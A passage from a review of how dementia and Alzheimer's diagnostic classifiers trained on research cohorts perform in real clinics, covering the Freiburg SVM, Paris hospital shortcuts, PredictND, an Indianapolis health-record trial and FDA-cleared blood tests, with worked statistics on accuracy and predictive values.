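The figures of 0.96 and 0.76 come from different comparisons. Other researchers, including Michopoulou, Prosser and colleagues (2026) in *Alzheimer's disease diagnosis support for brain perfusion SPECT scans*, cite the fall between them as the loss a model suffers when it moves from research data to a clinic. In the training data, most people without Alzheimer's disease were healthy. ADNI and AIBL alone contributed more than 500 healthy people, while all sources together had fewer than 100 patients with other dementias. The Freiburg figure comes from 134 patients, which matches the total of 122 with Alzheimer's disease and 12 with frontotemporal dementia. Some of the fall would therefore probably have appeared on the training scans too if the SVM had only had to separate these two diseases.

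Because one of the two groups compared had only 12 people, the true AUC in Freiburg could plausibly be anywhere from 0.64 to 0.88. Even 0.88 is well below 0.96, so it is safe to conclude that the SVM did worse, but the size of the drop is uncertain.

A 2026 study in London, summarised by Yesil (2026) in *Alzheimer's AI Models Face Real World Drop*, used an easier comparison. The researchers applied two published models that classify people by the volumes of their brain regions to records from the South London and Maudsley NHS Foundation Trust. The records covered 711 people with AD, 281 with MCI and 255 without cognitive complaints.

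| Model | Balanced accuracy in internal testing | Balanced accuracy in London | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CN against AD | 87.7% | 81.5% | 50% |
| CN, MCI and AD | 55.3% | 54.6% | 33% |

For the two-class model, the average error rate rose from 12.3% to 18.5%. Yesil attributes many of the errors to people without Alzheimer's disease whose hippocampi had shrunk for other reasons. If the error rate was the same in both classes, the model labelled about 47 of the 255 people without complaints as having AD. The three-class model's accuracy barely fell in London, but it was already low in its original tests.

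The London researchers also compared scans of 93 people taken on machines with magnetic field strengths of 1.5 and 3 tesla. The two-class model put 81 of them (87%) in the same class both times. Yesil counts this as stability, and it does suggest that scanner strength was not the main problem. But the other 12 people were classified differently on the two machines, which is a lot for a test meant to support a diagnosis, especially because the task was the easy one.

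Morin, Samper-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Accuracy of MRI Classification Algorithms in a Tertiary Memory Center*, tested a classifier on distinctions closer to the ones a doctor has to make. They studied 239 patients of the Pitié-Salpêtrière hospital in Paris who had late-onset or early-onset Alzheimer's disease, one of five other degenerative conditions, or depression. For every pair of these eight diagnoses, they trained a linear SVM on grey-matter maps from the hospital's own patients and tested it on patients held back from training. For three of the pairs, two neuroradiologists who specialised in dementia classified the same scans without any other information about the patients.

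| Pair of diagnoses | SVM | Two neuroradiologists | Hippocampal volume alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late-onset Alzheimer's and depression | 73% | 77% and 72% | 71% |
| Early-onset Alzheimer's and frontotemporal dementia | 82% | 72% and 75% | 60% |
| Late-onset Alzheimer's and Lewy body dementia | 52% | 57% and 63% | 62% |

The figures are balanced accuracies, so guessing would score 50%. The SVM did about as well as the specialists on depression and better on frontotemporal dementia. Neither the SVM nor the specialists could reliably distinguish Alzheimer's disease from Lewy body dementia on a scan.

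Morin and colleagues did not train their SVM on ADNI, so a change of hospital could not have lowered its accuracy, yet its results still ranged from 52% to 90% depending on the pair of diagnoses. Much of the gap between ADNI accuracy and clinic accuracy in the Freiburg study therefore comes from the difficulty of telling some diagnoses apart. Better adaptation of an ADNI model to a new scanner would not close that part of the gap, because a standard MRI scan contains little information about some of these distinctions.

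The highest score, 90%, was for distinguishing early-onset Alzheimer's disease from a memory complaint with normal test results. The comparison group had only 12 people, so each one accounts for about four points of balanced accuracy. Morin and colleagues thought this group was too small for training, so they used a classifier trained on patients with depression.

Many ADNI models rely on the hippocampus, but its volume separated late-onset Alzheimer's disease from two other dementias at only about chance level. Balanced accuracy was 46% against the semantic variant of primary progressive aphasia, which begins with loss of word meaning, and 48% against the behavioural form of frontotemporal dementia. The SVM, which used the whole pattern of grey matter, reached 73% and 74% on the same comparisons.

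### From 1,303 referrals to 166 patients

Hospital studies select their patients too. In Freiburg, the numbers shrank at each step.

| Step | Patients |
|---|---|
| Referred and screened | 1,303 |
| Doctors requested an MRI scan | 342 |
| Entered the study | 327 |
| Analysed | 166 |

The 166 patients were 13% of those screened. Klöppel and colleagues did not change the clinic's routine, so a patient could enter only if the doctors wanted an MRI scan anyway. This excluded people with normal cognition, a recent scan, or an obvious other cause of their symptoms, such as a stroke or severe depression. Doctors also tended to send people with a very typical history of dementia for a CT scan instead, which the clinic could do during the same visit.

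Klöppel and colleagues point out that the lack of typical patients made the test harder for the SVM. But the researchers also made it easier by removing 32 of the 195 people who entered the dementia part of the study. These people had no diagnosis, or one that did not fit any of the SVM's classes, such as dementia of unknown origin or progressive supranuclear palsy. A model in daily use would have to classify them too, and each result would be wrong or impossible to check. The SVM's four probabilities always add up to 100%, so they cannot show that none of its diseases fits.

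Morin and colleagues started with 992 consecutive patients who had come to the hospital with cognitive problems and had a spinal tap. They removed 342 (34%) who had mixed disease, vascular disease or an unclear diagnosis, and another 380 whose scans came from elsewhere. The reported accuracies apply to patients with one clear disease, and the accuracy for all 992 would probably have been lower.

Klöppel and colleagues set their criteria for usefulness in advance, which is good practice. The SVM had to give at least one diagnosis with a PPV above 90% for at least 15% of patients, or rule one out with an NPV above 95% for at least 25%. But the mix of diseases in Freiburg makes some of these criteria easy to meet. When the SVM had to decide only between Alzheimer's disease and frontotemporal dementia, its PPV for Alzheimer's was above 90% at every cut-off. Labelling all 134 patients as having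 Alzheimer's would have given a PPV of 91%, because 122 of them did. Similarly, ruling out Lewy body dementia for all 138 patients with dementia would have given an NPV of 97%.

The SVM did add information beyond these baselines. Its PPV for Alzheimer's disease rose further as its score rose, so a high score was more reliable than a low one. But its NPV was low at every cut-off. Patients it classified as not having Alzheimer's disease often had it, so a doctor could not have used a negative result to rule the disease out.

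### Contrast agent and blurred scans

The Freiburg scans came from one machine with one protocol, whereas hospital archives contain scans taken on many machines for many reasons. *Evaluation of MRI-based machine learning approaches for computer-aided diagnosis of dementia* (2023) used scans from 39 hospitals in the Greater Paris data warehouse and compared the results with those on ADNI. The study examined how the mix of scans in the training set affected the score, so it tests methods developed on ADNI more than it tests finished ADNI models.

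The researchers found that two properties of the scans, image quality and whether the patient had received a contrast agent, had raised balanced accuracy by more than 17 percentage points. After removing this advantage, they described the performance as "very poor". Even with it, the classifiers did considerably worse than on ADNI.

Staff inject a contrast agent, usually based on the metal gadolinium, to make blood vessels and some kinds of damaged tissue look brighter. Doctors often request it when they suspect a tumour or inflammation, but usually not when they want to look for brain shrinkage, so bright vessels hint that the doctor was not looking for dementia. Blurring may point to dementia, because a confused patient finds it harder to lie still.

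An invented example shows how much such a hint can be worth. Suppose 60% of the patients without dementia received contrast, but only 26% of those with dementia did. A program that answers "no dementia" whenever there is contrast, and "dementia" otherwise, is right about 60% of the patients without dementia and 74% of the patients with it. Its balanced accuracy is 67%, which is 17 points better than guessing, and it has used no information about the brain. In general, a single yes-or-no feature of this kind gives a balanced accuracy of

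50% + (difference between the two groups' shares) / 2

Researchers call this shortcut learning. It is also called the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in early-1900s Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to small movements by the person asking the question.

Shortcuts are harder to detect than the leakage that was probable in Li and colleagues' data. Splitting the data by person does not help, because contrast is just as visible in a new patient's scan, so accuracy on held-back patients from the same hospitals will stay high. Accuracy falls when the link between the feature and the diagnosis changes, for example when a hospital changes its rules about contrast. It also falls if doctors use the classifier as intended, on people with suspected dementia, because few of them receive contrast and its absence is almost no help in identifying who is ill.

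ADNI's structural scans follow a standard protocol without contrast, so this shortcut cannot inflate an accuracy measured on ADNI. But a model trained on ADNI has no examples of scans with contrast, and the usual software for measuring brain regions is also meant for scans without it. A hospital would have to leave out patients scanned with contrast or convert their images first.

Even well-run studies may contain other shortcuts. *Image encoded biological and non biological variables may be used as shortcuts* reports that deep networks could identify the site where an ordinary MRI scan was taken with 85% accuracy. Evening out the brightness of the images did not remove this information. Accuracy fell to 54% when the networks received only maps of how each brain's shape differs from a template. If one centre in a study enrolled more people with AD than another, a network could use the site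 as a clue to the diagnosis. Klöppel and colleagues had the same concern about their training data, because the scans of the rarer dementias came from only a few machines. Their SVM could have learned to tell the machines apart, which would have raised its training AUC of 0.97 for frontotemporal dementia without improving its performance on the Freiburg patients.

Poor image quality does not always make a classifier less accurate. In Freiburg, excluding the 24 low-quality scans did not substantially change how well the SVM separated Alzheimer's disease from frontotemporal dementia. Morin and colleagues excluded only 7 of 282 patients because of poor images or software failures, although the scans came from four machines with varying settings, and half came from a weak 1-tesla scanner. The Paris hospitals' result was distorted because quality and contrast differed between people with and without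 dementia. A team can test for this, as the Paris researchers did, by matching the two groups on quality and contrast and measuring accuracy again.

### Billing codes and diagnoses that used the scan

The Paris researchers could not ask a panel of neurologists to diagnose everyone in the archive, so they used the International Classification of Diseases codes that hospitals assign to patients for administration and billing. These codes let researchers study thousands of ordinary patients cheaply, but they show only what the hospital recorded. Someone with undiagnosed dementia who goes to hospital with a broken hip may leave without a dementia code, and would then count as not having dementia.

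Errors in the codes lower the measured accuracy even if the classifier is good. Let *a* be the share of people with a dementia code who have dementia, and *b* the share of people without a code who do not. If the classifier's mistakes are unrelated to the coding mistakes, then

measured balanced accuracy = 50% + (a + b − 1) × (true balanced accuracy − 50%)

If 80% of the dementia codes are right and 90% of the people without a code have no dementia, then *a* + *b* − 1 is 0.7, and a classifier with a true balanced accuracy of 85% would score 74.5% because of the wrong codes. Wrong codes could hardly make good performance look "very poor" unless most of the codes were close to worthless. They also cannot easily explain the 17-point drop, because the codes were equally unreliable before and after the researchers dealt with contrast and quality.

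A panel of doctors assigned the Freiburg labels using published criteria, which makes the labels much better than codes. But the panel looked at the same MRI scans that the SVM used. This is a weaker form of the incorporation bias in Hashmi's study, because the doctors also had the history, the examination and the cognitive tests. They were certain of the type of dementia in 42% of cases before they saw the scan and in 80% afterwards. A scan that misleadingly looked like Alzheimer's disease could therefore have led both the panel and the SVM to the same wrong diagnosis.

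Klöppel and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and expect it to matter mainly for patients with clear, localised shrinkage. They suggest diagnosing patients without the MRI scan and checking the diagnosis with biomarkers, but they had too few reliably diagnosed patients with the rarer dementias to do this. The AUCs did not change when they restricted the analysis to patients with a PET scan. Because of the overlap, they also could not compare the SVM with the doctors on the type of dementia, since the doctors' opinion after the scan was no longer independent of the reference diagnosis.

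Morin and colleagues had the most reliable diagnoses of these studies. Three neurologists agreed on each one without seeing the classifier's results, and every patient had amyloid and tau measured in spinal fluid. The neurologists also used brain images, so the diagnoses were not fully independent of the classifier's input. Still, the study's Alzheimer's group is less likely than ADNI's to include people without amyloid.

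### Training on a clinic's own patients

If research data differ from clinic data, one solution is to train on clinic data. Michopoulou and colleagues did this at a cognitive disorders clinic in Southampton, England, using SPECT, a scan that shows blood flow in the brain and costs less than PET. They trained a logistic regression on 420 patients and tested it on 443 others enrolled prospectively. They excluded nobody who had been referred with a cognitive complaint and had a scan.

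The model identified Alzheimer's disease with an AUC of 0.86, a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 72%. Of the 443 patients, 183 had the disease. The model found about 159 of them and wrongly classified about 73 of the other 260 as having it, so its PPV was 68%. Its accuracy was 78%, compared with 59% for always answering "not Alzheimer's". This is lower than most ADNI papers report, but it was measured on nearly all the patients who came to one clinic for a scan, including those with several diseases at once.

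The Southampton test is harder than separating AD from healthy volunteers because it compares AD patients with other patients. Michopoulou and colleagues mention a model by Ni and colleagues that was first trained on ADNI's PET scans and then reached an AUC of 0.90 on 247 SPECT scans, but only against healthy controls. A weakness of the Southampton labels is that the neurologists had a quantified analysis of the same SPECT scan when they made the diagnosis. Low blood flow at the back of the brain is a known sign of Alzheimer's disease. The model's only input was blood flow in one such region, the precuneus, so some of the 0.86 must reflect the neurologists' use of that sign.

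A model trained at one clinic may also fail at another. Morin and colleagues tested their SVM only on patients at their own hospital, and Michopoulou and colleagues tested theirs only in Southampton. Training on hospital scans also introduces shortcuts that ADNI's uniform protocol keeps out. Mixed training data may be better. *The reliability of a deep learning model in clinical out-of-distribution MRI data* found that a network did better on scans from unfamiliar sources when its training data covered more scanners and protocols. It recommends testing on several external cohorts, since results from a single cohort can be misleading.

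However, Klöppel and colleagues had already trained on scans from more than 50 machines, and the separation between dementias was still poor. Scans from varied machines cannot make up for the diseases that ADNI excludes, so training scans of patients with those diseases have to come from elsewhere.

### Predicting who will get worse

Doctors in Freiburg needed the most help with MCI. The share of cases in which they were more than 90% certain whether the patient would progress to dementia was only 10% before the MRI scan and 29% after it. To predict progression, Klöppel and colleagues trained the SVM on ADNI alone, using 274 people whose MCI had stayed stable and 116 who had developed Alzheimer's dementia within two years.

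| | Training data (ADNI) | Freiburg, SVM | Freiburg, clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Balanced accuracy | 77% | 59% | – |

The balanced accuracy fell further than the AUC, which suggests that the SVM still ranked patients fairly well but its cut-off no longer fitted. At the standard cut-off, it correctly classified 3 of the 12 patients who got worse and 15 of the 16 who stayed stable. Its PPV stayed below 90% and its NPV below 95%.

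The clinicians seem to have done better than the SVM, but they had the advantage of knowing the history, the cognitive test results and the radiologist's report as well as the scan. The study also had too few patients to settle which was better. Klöppel and colleagues had to drop 104 of the 132 people with MCI, mostly because they had not been followed for long enough. With 28 left, the SVM's true AUC could be anywhere from about 0.53 to 0.93.

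The best evidence in favour of ADNI-trained models comes from the same task, predicting whether people with MCI will stay stable or develop Alzheimer's disease. In *Robust and interpretable AI-guided marker for early dementia prediction*, Lee, Vaghari and colleagues (2024) trained a model on ADNI data and validated it with patients from memory clinics in the UK and Singapore. They chose inputs that clinics already collect, cognitive tests and structural MRI, so that hospitals could use the model without PET scans or spinal taps.

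In *New AI Model Predicts Disease Progression in Early Alzheimer's Disease*, Thornber reports a sensitivity of 82.4%, a specificity of 80.9% and an AUC of 0.84 for the model. Thornber also gives an accuracy of 86%, but accuracy on the same patients always lies between sensitivity and specificity, so it should be about 82%.

These are good results for a difficult task. Michopoulou and colleagues estimate that roughly one in three people with MCI go on to develop dementia. Among 300 such patients, Lee and colleagues' model would correctly flag 82 of the 100 who progress and wrongly flag 38 of the 200 who do not. A patient's chance of progressing would be 68% after a positive result and 10% after a negative one, compared with 33% before the test. That difference is large enough to affect how soon a doctor sees a patient again.

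Lee and colleagues' model most likely did better than the Freiburg SVM because it used the cognitive tests. Models that used only scans, including Bron and colleagues' SVM, have done worse at this task, and in ADNI the MMSE alone predicted later Alzheimer's disease much better than MRI did. Lee and colleagues' AUC of 0.84 is also close to the 0.81 of the Freiburg clinicians, who had both the tests and the scan.

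Using cognitive scores is less circular here than in Hashmi's model, because the scores come from the first visit and the diagnosis from a later one. Some overlap remains, and someone who starts just above the cutoff for dementia needs only a small decline to cross it. But patients and families still find it useful to know who is close to that cutoff.

The 82% sensitivity is for the whole study, and sensitivity could have been much lower in a particular clinic, just as XGBoost's differed between AIBL and OASIS-3. The model also chooses only between stable MCI and Alzheimer's disease. It therefore cannot correctly classify patients with MCI who develop another dementia, like the Freiburg patient who developed frontotemporal dementia and whom Klöppel and colleagues left out of their analysis.

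The University of Cambridge (2024), where most of the team works, wants to use the tool to direct patients to the right treatment and match them with clinical trials. Because ADNI resembles a trial population, the evidence is stronger for matching people to trials than for general use in clinics. For clinics, the most informative next test would give the model and the doctors the same cognitive scores and scans, then compare their forecasts with what happens to the patients over several years. The doctors in Freiburg made such forecasts on a six-point scale, which took little extra time and allowed a direct comparison with the SVM.

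## Three diagnostic aids tested in clinical care

A classifier's accuracy on stored data does not show whether doctors who see its results make better decisions. To find out, researchers have to give doctors the results and record what they do with them. Researchers have done this with a decision-support program in European memory clinics, a marker computed from health records in Indianapolis, and blood tests for Alzheimer's proteins.

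### PredictND in European memory clinics

Doctors in memory clinics often have a dozen test results for one patient. According to *Use of a digital tool to support the diagnostic process*, they lack guidelines for interpreting these tests, and clinics differ widely in how they use them. PredictND is a program that combines a patient's age, cognitive scores, spinal-fluid proteins and MRI measurements, and it still works when some are missing.

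For each measurement, the program uses the patient's own value as a cut-off on its training data, which came from people with AD and controls. It calculates the share of the AD group that this cut-off would miss (FN) and the share of controls that it would wrongly flag (FP). The measurement's fitness is FN / (FN + FP). A very abnormal value would miss many people with AD and flag few controls, so its fitness is close to 1. Each measurement also has a relevance, which is its sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1. The patient's index is the average fitness, weighted by relevance:

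index = Σ (relevance × fitness) / Σ relevance

Suppose a memory score has a fitness of 0.75 and a relevance of 0.6, and hippocampal volume has a fitness of 0.40 and a relevance of 0.4. The index is then 0.45 + 0.16 = 0.61, slightly on the AD side of the middle. The program displays each test as a coloured box whose size shows its weight, so the doctor can see which results affect the index most.

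*Data-Driven Differential Diagnosis of Dementia Using Multiclass Disease State Index Classifier* reports that the classifier had a balanced accuracy of 82.3% over five diagnostic groups on past records from one specialist clinic, where guessing would score 20%. Many ADNI papers report only this kind of result, but PredictND's developers went on to test the program with doctors.

*Impact of a Clinical Decision Support Tool on Dementia Diagnostics* (2019) describes a prospective study that recruited 779 patients with memory complaints, MCI or dementia and followed 747 of them for at least a year. A doctor recorded the cause of each patient's symptoms and a confidence rating from 0 to 100, first without the decision support tool and then with it. The diagnosis at follow-up was the reference standard. Doctors changed 13% of their diagnoses after seeing the tool's analysis, but their accuracy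 did not change significantly. Their confidence rose by 3 points on average.

The companion study *Impact of a clinical decision support tool on prediction of progression* (Bruun, Frederiksen and colleagues, 2019) followed 429 patients from four clinics who had MCI or a memory complaint with normal test results. Doctors predicted who would get worse, and the follow-up diagnosis came from a clinician who did not know their predictions. After an average of 1.7 years, 84 patients had got worse. The counts in the table are calculated from the published rates.

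| Prediction by | Found, of 84 who got worse | False alarms, of 345 who did not | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 56 | 73 | 76% |
| Doctors with PredictND | 50 | 65 | 77% |
| PredictND alone | 53 | about 59 | 79% |
| "Stable" for everyone | 0 | 0 | 80% |

The doctors changed 56 predictions after using PredictND, 29 correctly and 27 incorrectly. They raised eight fewer false alarms but missed six more of the patients who got worse. If a missed case does more harm than a false alarm, these doctors did slightly worse with the program, although a difference of six patients could be due to chance.

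Some of the 27 changed predictions that counted as incorrect may have come true later. One 76-year-old woman with MCI had an index of 0.51, in the middle of the scale. Her doctor first expected her to stay stable, then predicted Alzheimer's dementia after using the program. She still had MCI two years later, so the new prediction counted as wrong. But a clinician diagnosed Alzheimer's dementia at a visit in the third year, after the project had ended.

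### Why the doctors became more confident

In the companion study, doctors' confidence rose by 4 points on average, by 5 for correct predictions and by 2 for incorrect ones. Doctors also rated their confidence as low, moderate or high, and this rating went up for 106 patients. Bruun and colleagues point out that 78% of these 106 predictions were correct. The share for all predictions was 77%, so a rise in confidence was hardly a sign that the doctor was right. The rating went up for 83 of the 330 correct predictions (25%) and for 23 of the 99 incorrect ones (23%).

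A doctor who is right 77% of the time can reasonably become more confident when a second opinion agrees. If the second opinion is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the doctor's, the chance that both are right, given that they agree, is

0.77² / (0.77² + 0.23²) = 92%

If the second opinion only repeats the doctor's reasoning, the chance stays at 77%. PredictND lies somewhere between these cases because it uses test results the doctor has already read. If a patient slept badly before the memory test, the misleading score will affect both the doctor's judgment and PredictND's output.

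The study design could also have raised doctors' confidence. The same doctor assessed each patient twice, usually about a month apart, and the study had no comparison group of doctors who reassessed patients without the program. Thinking about a patient again may make a doctor more confident even without new information.

Extra confidence can still help patients when it is justified. A 46-year-old man with a family history of early dementia had trouble finding words, and his index was 0.06. His doctor's confidence that he would stay stable rose from 55 to 80, and he was still stable 18 months later. The program was most reliable at such extremes. Among the 203 patients with an index of at most 0.2 or at least 0.8, PredictND alone was right for about 96%, doctors alone for about 90%, and doctors with the program for about 93%. Predicting "stable" for everyone would have been right for about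 91%. Bruun and colleagues conclude that the doctors could have trusted the program more in these cases, and the data support this. But only about 18 of the 203 patients got worse, so the evidence that the program can identify patients who will decline is weak.

### Commercial software for measuring brain volume

Hospitals can already buy software that measures a patient's brain volumes on an MRI scan and compares them with those of healthy people of the same age. A review, *The role of magnetic resonance imaging in the diagnosis and prognosis*, names NeuroQuant as an FDA-approved example. Without such software, radiologists judge shrinkage by eye using rating scales. *Automatic MRI Volumetry Assisted Visual Assessment of the Medial Temporal Lobe* notes that these scales depend on the reader's experience and need different cut-offs for different ages, which automated measurement could help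 with.

In *Technical and clinical validation of commercial automated volumetric MRI tools*, Pemberton, Zaki and colleagues (2021) looked for published evidence on 17 such products with regulatory approval. Eleven companies had published some technical validation, such as tests of whether the software measures volume correctly. Only four had published a clinical validation in people with dementia.

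In *Automated quantitative MRI volumetry reports support diagnostic interpretation in dementia* (Pemberton, Goodkin and colleagues, 2021), nine readers judged 45 MRI scans, each with and without a volume report. The scans came from people with Alzheimer's disease, people with frontotemporal dementia and healthy controls. The readers detected more of the cases of shrinkage with the report. However, accuracy rose significantly only among the consultants, the most experienced readers, so the software may help least where experts are scarce. The readers also knew nothing else about the patients, whereas a clinic doctor has the history and cognitive tests, which may already provide much of the information the report adds.

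In 2025, *Longitudinal automated brain volumetry versus expert visual assessment of atrophy progression* still described it as uncertain how well the software performs against expert readers in ordinary follow-up.

### A health-record marker in Indianapolis primary care

Most people with memory problems see a family doctor first, and many never get a diagnosis. Their health records may contain signs of dementia, such as missed appointments or complaints of forgetfulness. Jammeh, Carroll and colleagues (2018), in *Machine-learning based identification of undiagnosed dementia in primary care*, trained an SVM, a random forest, logistic regression and naive Bayes, a simple probability model, on records from 18 practices in Devon, England. Naive Bayes did best, with a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 87% on 850 patients with dementia and 2,213 without. At the same rates, it would find about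 720 cases and raise about 3,300 false alarms among all 25,708 patients in the dataset, 3% of whom had a dementia diagnosis. Some of the false alarms would be people with undiagnosed dementia, whom the model was meant to find, but an accuracy study cannot show whether doctors would go on to diagnose them.

*Digital Detection of Dementia in Primary Care* (Boustani, Ben Miled and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in nine primary-care clinics in low-income neighbourhoods of Indianapolis. The trial randomly assigned the clinics to usual care, to a machine-learning marker computed from health records, or to the marker plus a questionnaire. The 5,325 patients were 65 or older and had no recorded dementia or MCI. The questionnaire has ten multiple-choice questions about memory, mood and daily life and takes under three minutes. If either tool gave a positive result, the doctor received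 a message giving the main reasons for it and recommending referral to a specialist brain clinic. The main outcome was a new diagnosis code for dementia or MCI within a year.

| Clinics | Patients | Had diagnostic tests | New diagnosis | Adjusted odds of a diagnosis, compared with usual care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 1,724 | 29.0% | 12.4% | – |
| Marker only | 1,300 | 27.8% | 10.3% | 0.84 (95% interval 0.63–1.11) |
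| Marker and questionnaire | 2,301 | 36.7% | 15.4% | 1.31 (95% interval 1.05–1.64) |

The marker was equally accurate in both groups of clinics that used it, but doctors in only one group made more diagnoses than under usual care. No one could have predicted this difference from test-set accuracy.

The marker did identify patients at higher risk. Among patients in the combined group who did not complete the questionnaire, 24% of those with a positive marker received a diagnosis within a year, compared with 11% of those with a negative one. But it flagged 663 of these 1,825 patients, more than a third, and 131 of the 290 who received a diagnosis had a negative marker. This implies a sensitivity of 55% and a specificity of 67% against the recorded diagnoses, compared with the 76% and 80% that Boustani and colleagues cite from earlier work. Missing diagnoses in the records could account for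 some of the gap. (The trial report also gives the marker's earlier accuracy as 80% in one place and 85% in another, but only 80% fits that sensitivity and specificity.)

The reason adding the questionnaire made a difference is less clear, because only 476 of the 2,301 patients (21%) completed it. Of those, 65 (14%) received a diagnosis, compared with 16% of the other 1,825. The combined clinics made about 71 more diagnoses than they would have at the usual-care rate, nearly all of them in people who had not answered the questions. People with failing memory may be less likely to complete an online form, which would lower the diagnosis rate among those who did, but the answers themselves can explain little of the rise.

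Boustani and colleagues suggest that the questionnaire made doctors trust the marker more. The trial cannot test this because no clinics used the questionnaire alone. The clinics may also have differed from the start, since each group had only three and the number of eligible patients per clinic ranged from 27 to 1,131. The marker-only clinics diagnosed 2.1 percentage points fewer patients than the usual-care clinics. A marker that alerts doctors to possible dementia is unlikely to reduce diagnoses, so this gap is probably due to chance or differences between clinics, and the rise in the combined group was only 3 points. That rise is still significant in a statistical model that allows for variation between clinics, but the interval for the increase in the odds runs from 5% to 64%. *Digital detection of dementia (D3)*, the trial's protocol, planned for 7,200 patients in Indiana and south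 Florida, and a second population would have helped settle the question.

The trial is good evidence that the combined approach led doctors to order more tests and record more diagnoses, but it did not measure whether the diagnoses were right. A doctor who has just received a warning may be more likely to enter a code for MCI, and incorrect codes also counted towards the outcome. The specialist clinic's thorough assessment, with an interview of a relative, cognitive tests and a brain scan, should have prevented some errors for the patients who went there. Specialists who did not know which clinic a patient came from could re-examine a sample of newly diagnosed patients to find out how many errors remained. Showing a benefit would take longer, because researchers would have to follow the patients' health, treatment or care. Boustani and colleagues cite the US Preventive Services Task Force,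 which found too little evidence to recommend for or against screening older people for cognitive impairment.

The group has also used XGBoost to build newer markers. Boustani, Prince and colleagues (2025), in *Passive digital markers (PDMs) for Early Detection of ADRD*, trained them on the records of 204 primary-care patients. Their reference standard was a panel's diagnosis after a full cognitive assessment, which is a better standard than a diagnosis code. It would take another trial to find out whether alerts from these markers would change what doctors do.

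### A blood test that measures the disease

On 16 May 2025 the FDA cleared the first blood test to help diagnose Alzheimer's disease, made by Fujirebio. The laboratory measures two proteins in plasma, the liquid part of blood, and divides the level of p-tau217, a form of tau that rises with the disease, by the level of amyloid-beta 1-42, which falls. A ratio of 0.00738 or more is positive, 0.00370 or less is negative, and anything in between is indeterminate.

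The FDA compared the test with amyloid PET scans or spinal-fluid results in 499 people with cognitive impairment. Of those with a positive blood result, 91.7% had amyloid by the reference test, and 97.3% of those with a negative result did not. These percentages exclude the people with an indeterminate result, who made up fewer than 20% of the group. If 20% had an indeterminate result, between 73% and 78% of all patients received a definite and correct one. An indeterminate result shows the doctor that another test is needed, whereas the classifiers of Li and colleagues and of Hashmi assign everyone to a group, including the people whose classification is least certain.

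FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* limits the test to people aged 50 and over who have signs of cognitive decline and are seen in specialist care, although the press release gives the age as 55. Doctors must interpret the result alongside other clinical information and must not use it for screening or as the only basis for a diagnosis. A positive result means that the patient probably has amyloid, but according to the summary it does not establish a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease.

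The Alzheimer's Association's 2025 guideline for specialist care sets two minimums for blood tests. A test used to decide who needs a PET scan or a spinal tap must have at least 90% sensitivity and 75% specificity, the same figures as in Hazan and colleagues' example. A test that replaces those procedures needs at least 90% on both. The FDA's press release gives predictive values instead. If half of the definite results in the study were positive, those values imply a sensitivity of about 97% and a specificity of about 92%, which would meet both minimums for people who got a definite result. In a practice where 20% of patients have amyloid, a positive result from the same test would be right only about 75% of the time.

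An ADNI classifier that separates Alzheimer's disease from normal cognition with 91% sensitivity and specificity does not meet the guideline's minimums, though its figures look high enough. Those minimums apply to detecting the disease's proteins in people who are already cognitively impaired, whereas the classifier's figures measure agreement with a clinical label in a group that includes healthy volunteers.

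According to the Wisconsin Registry for Alzheimer's Prevention's *WRAP research helps launch first FDA-cleared blood test for Alzheimer's* (2025), some of the samples used to evaluate the blood test came from research at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, including the registry's own. These research participants may differ from ordinary clinic patients, as ADNI participants do.

Problems also appeared after the test went on sale. In December 2025 Fujirebio told laboratories in 13 US states to stop using certain lots. According to FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Lumipulse G pTau217/BAmyloid 142 Plasma Ratio* (2026), some ratios came out too high, so patients without amyloid could receive a positive or indeterminate result. The cause was still under investigation when the FDA posted the notice in February 2026. The fault affected the test's analytical validity, and the clearance study could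 not have revealed it if the lots it used were sound. An AI classifier can fail in a similar way when a hospital updates the software that measures brain volumes.

Other blood tests have followed. National Geographic's *What Alzheimer’s Blood Tests Can’t Tell You About Your Dementia Risk* (2026) reports that four blood tests had FDA clearance by October 2026, two of them cleared that August.

### Doctors before and after a blood result

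In a 2024 study described by Deseret News (2024), a blood test was about 90% accurate at identifying Alzheimer's disease in people with symptoms. Without it, specialists were 73% accurate and primary-care doctors 63%. This comparison does not show how doctors would use the test's results.

Sebastian Palmqvist of Lund University in Sweden and colleagues have since studied 1,310 patients with MCI or dementia and 165 doctors. The Alzheimer's Association's *Alzheimer's Blood Test Could Bring Highly Accurate Diagnosis Into Everyday Clinical Care* (2026) gives their interim results from July 2026. The doctors recorded a diagnosis and a plan before and after they saw the result of PrecivityAD2, one of the tests cleared in August. Experts who did not know the blood results then made the reference diagnosis from the clinical assessment and either spinal fluid or an amyloid PET scan.

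| Doctors and patients | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Diagnoses changed | Plans changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists, 927 patients in specialist care | 74% | 89% | 21.6% | 49.2% |
| Primary-care doctors, 383 primary-care patients | 65% | 93% | 30.0% | 55.9% |

Specialists also assessed the primary-care patients. With the blood result, the specialists' accuracy rose from 76% to 94%, and the 11-point gap between the two groups of doctors disappeared.

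The change in a doctor's accuracy equals the share of diagnoses the doctor corrected minus the share the doctor changed from right to wrong. The primary-care doctors gained 28 percentage points of accuracy by changing 30% of their diagnoses, so nearly all the changes must have been right. The doctors who used PredictND to predict decline changed 13% of their predictions, and almost half of those changes were wrong.

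PredictND recombined results that doctors already had, while the blood test gave them information about amyloid and tau, which a primary-care doctor cannot detect with an interview or a memory test. Hashmi's XGBoost model resembles PredictND in this respect, because its main inputs are scores that the clinic has already collected.

The Swedish study does not show that the doctors' decisions improved patients' health. It had no comparison group of doctors who reconsidered their patients without a blood result, though a second look alone could hardly have raised accuracy from 65% to 93%. The reference diagnosis also included amyloid, so a good amyloid test was bound to bring doctors closer to it. Including amyloid is reasonable if the question is whether someone has Alzheimer's disease. An Alzheimer's Association official said that the results strongly suggest "great clinical utility". Changed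 plans are necessary for that, but patients benefit only if the new plans are better.

The doctors used the results cautiously. After a negative result, the share of primary-care doctors ready to make an immediate diagnosis rose from 12.9% to 25.0%. After a positive result, that share did not increase, and these doctors preferred to refer the patient to a specialist. Among specialists, the share ready to make an immediate diagnosis after a positive result rose from 1.9% to 55.4%.

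### What an ADNI accuracy leaves unmeasured

The table compares these studies with a typical ADNI accuracy.

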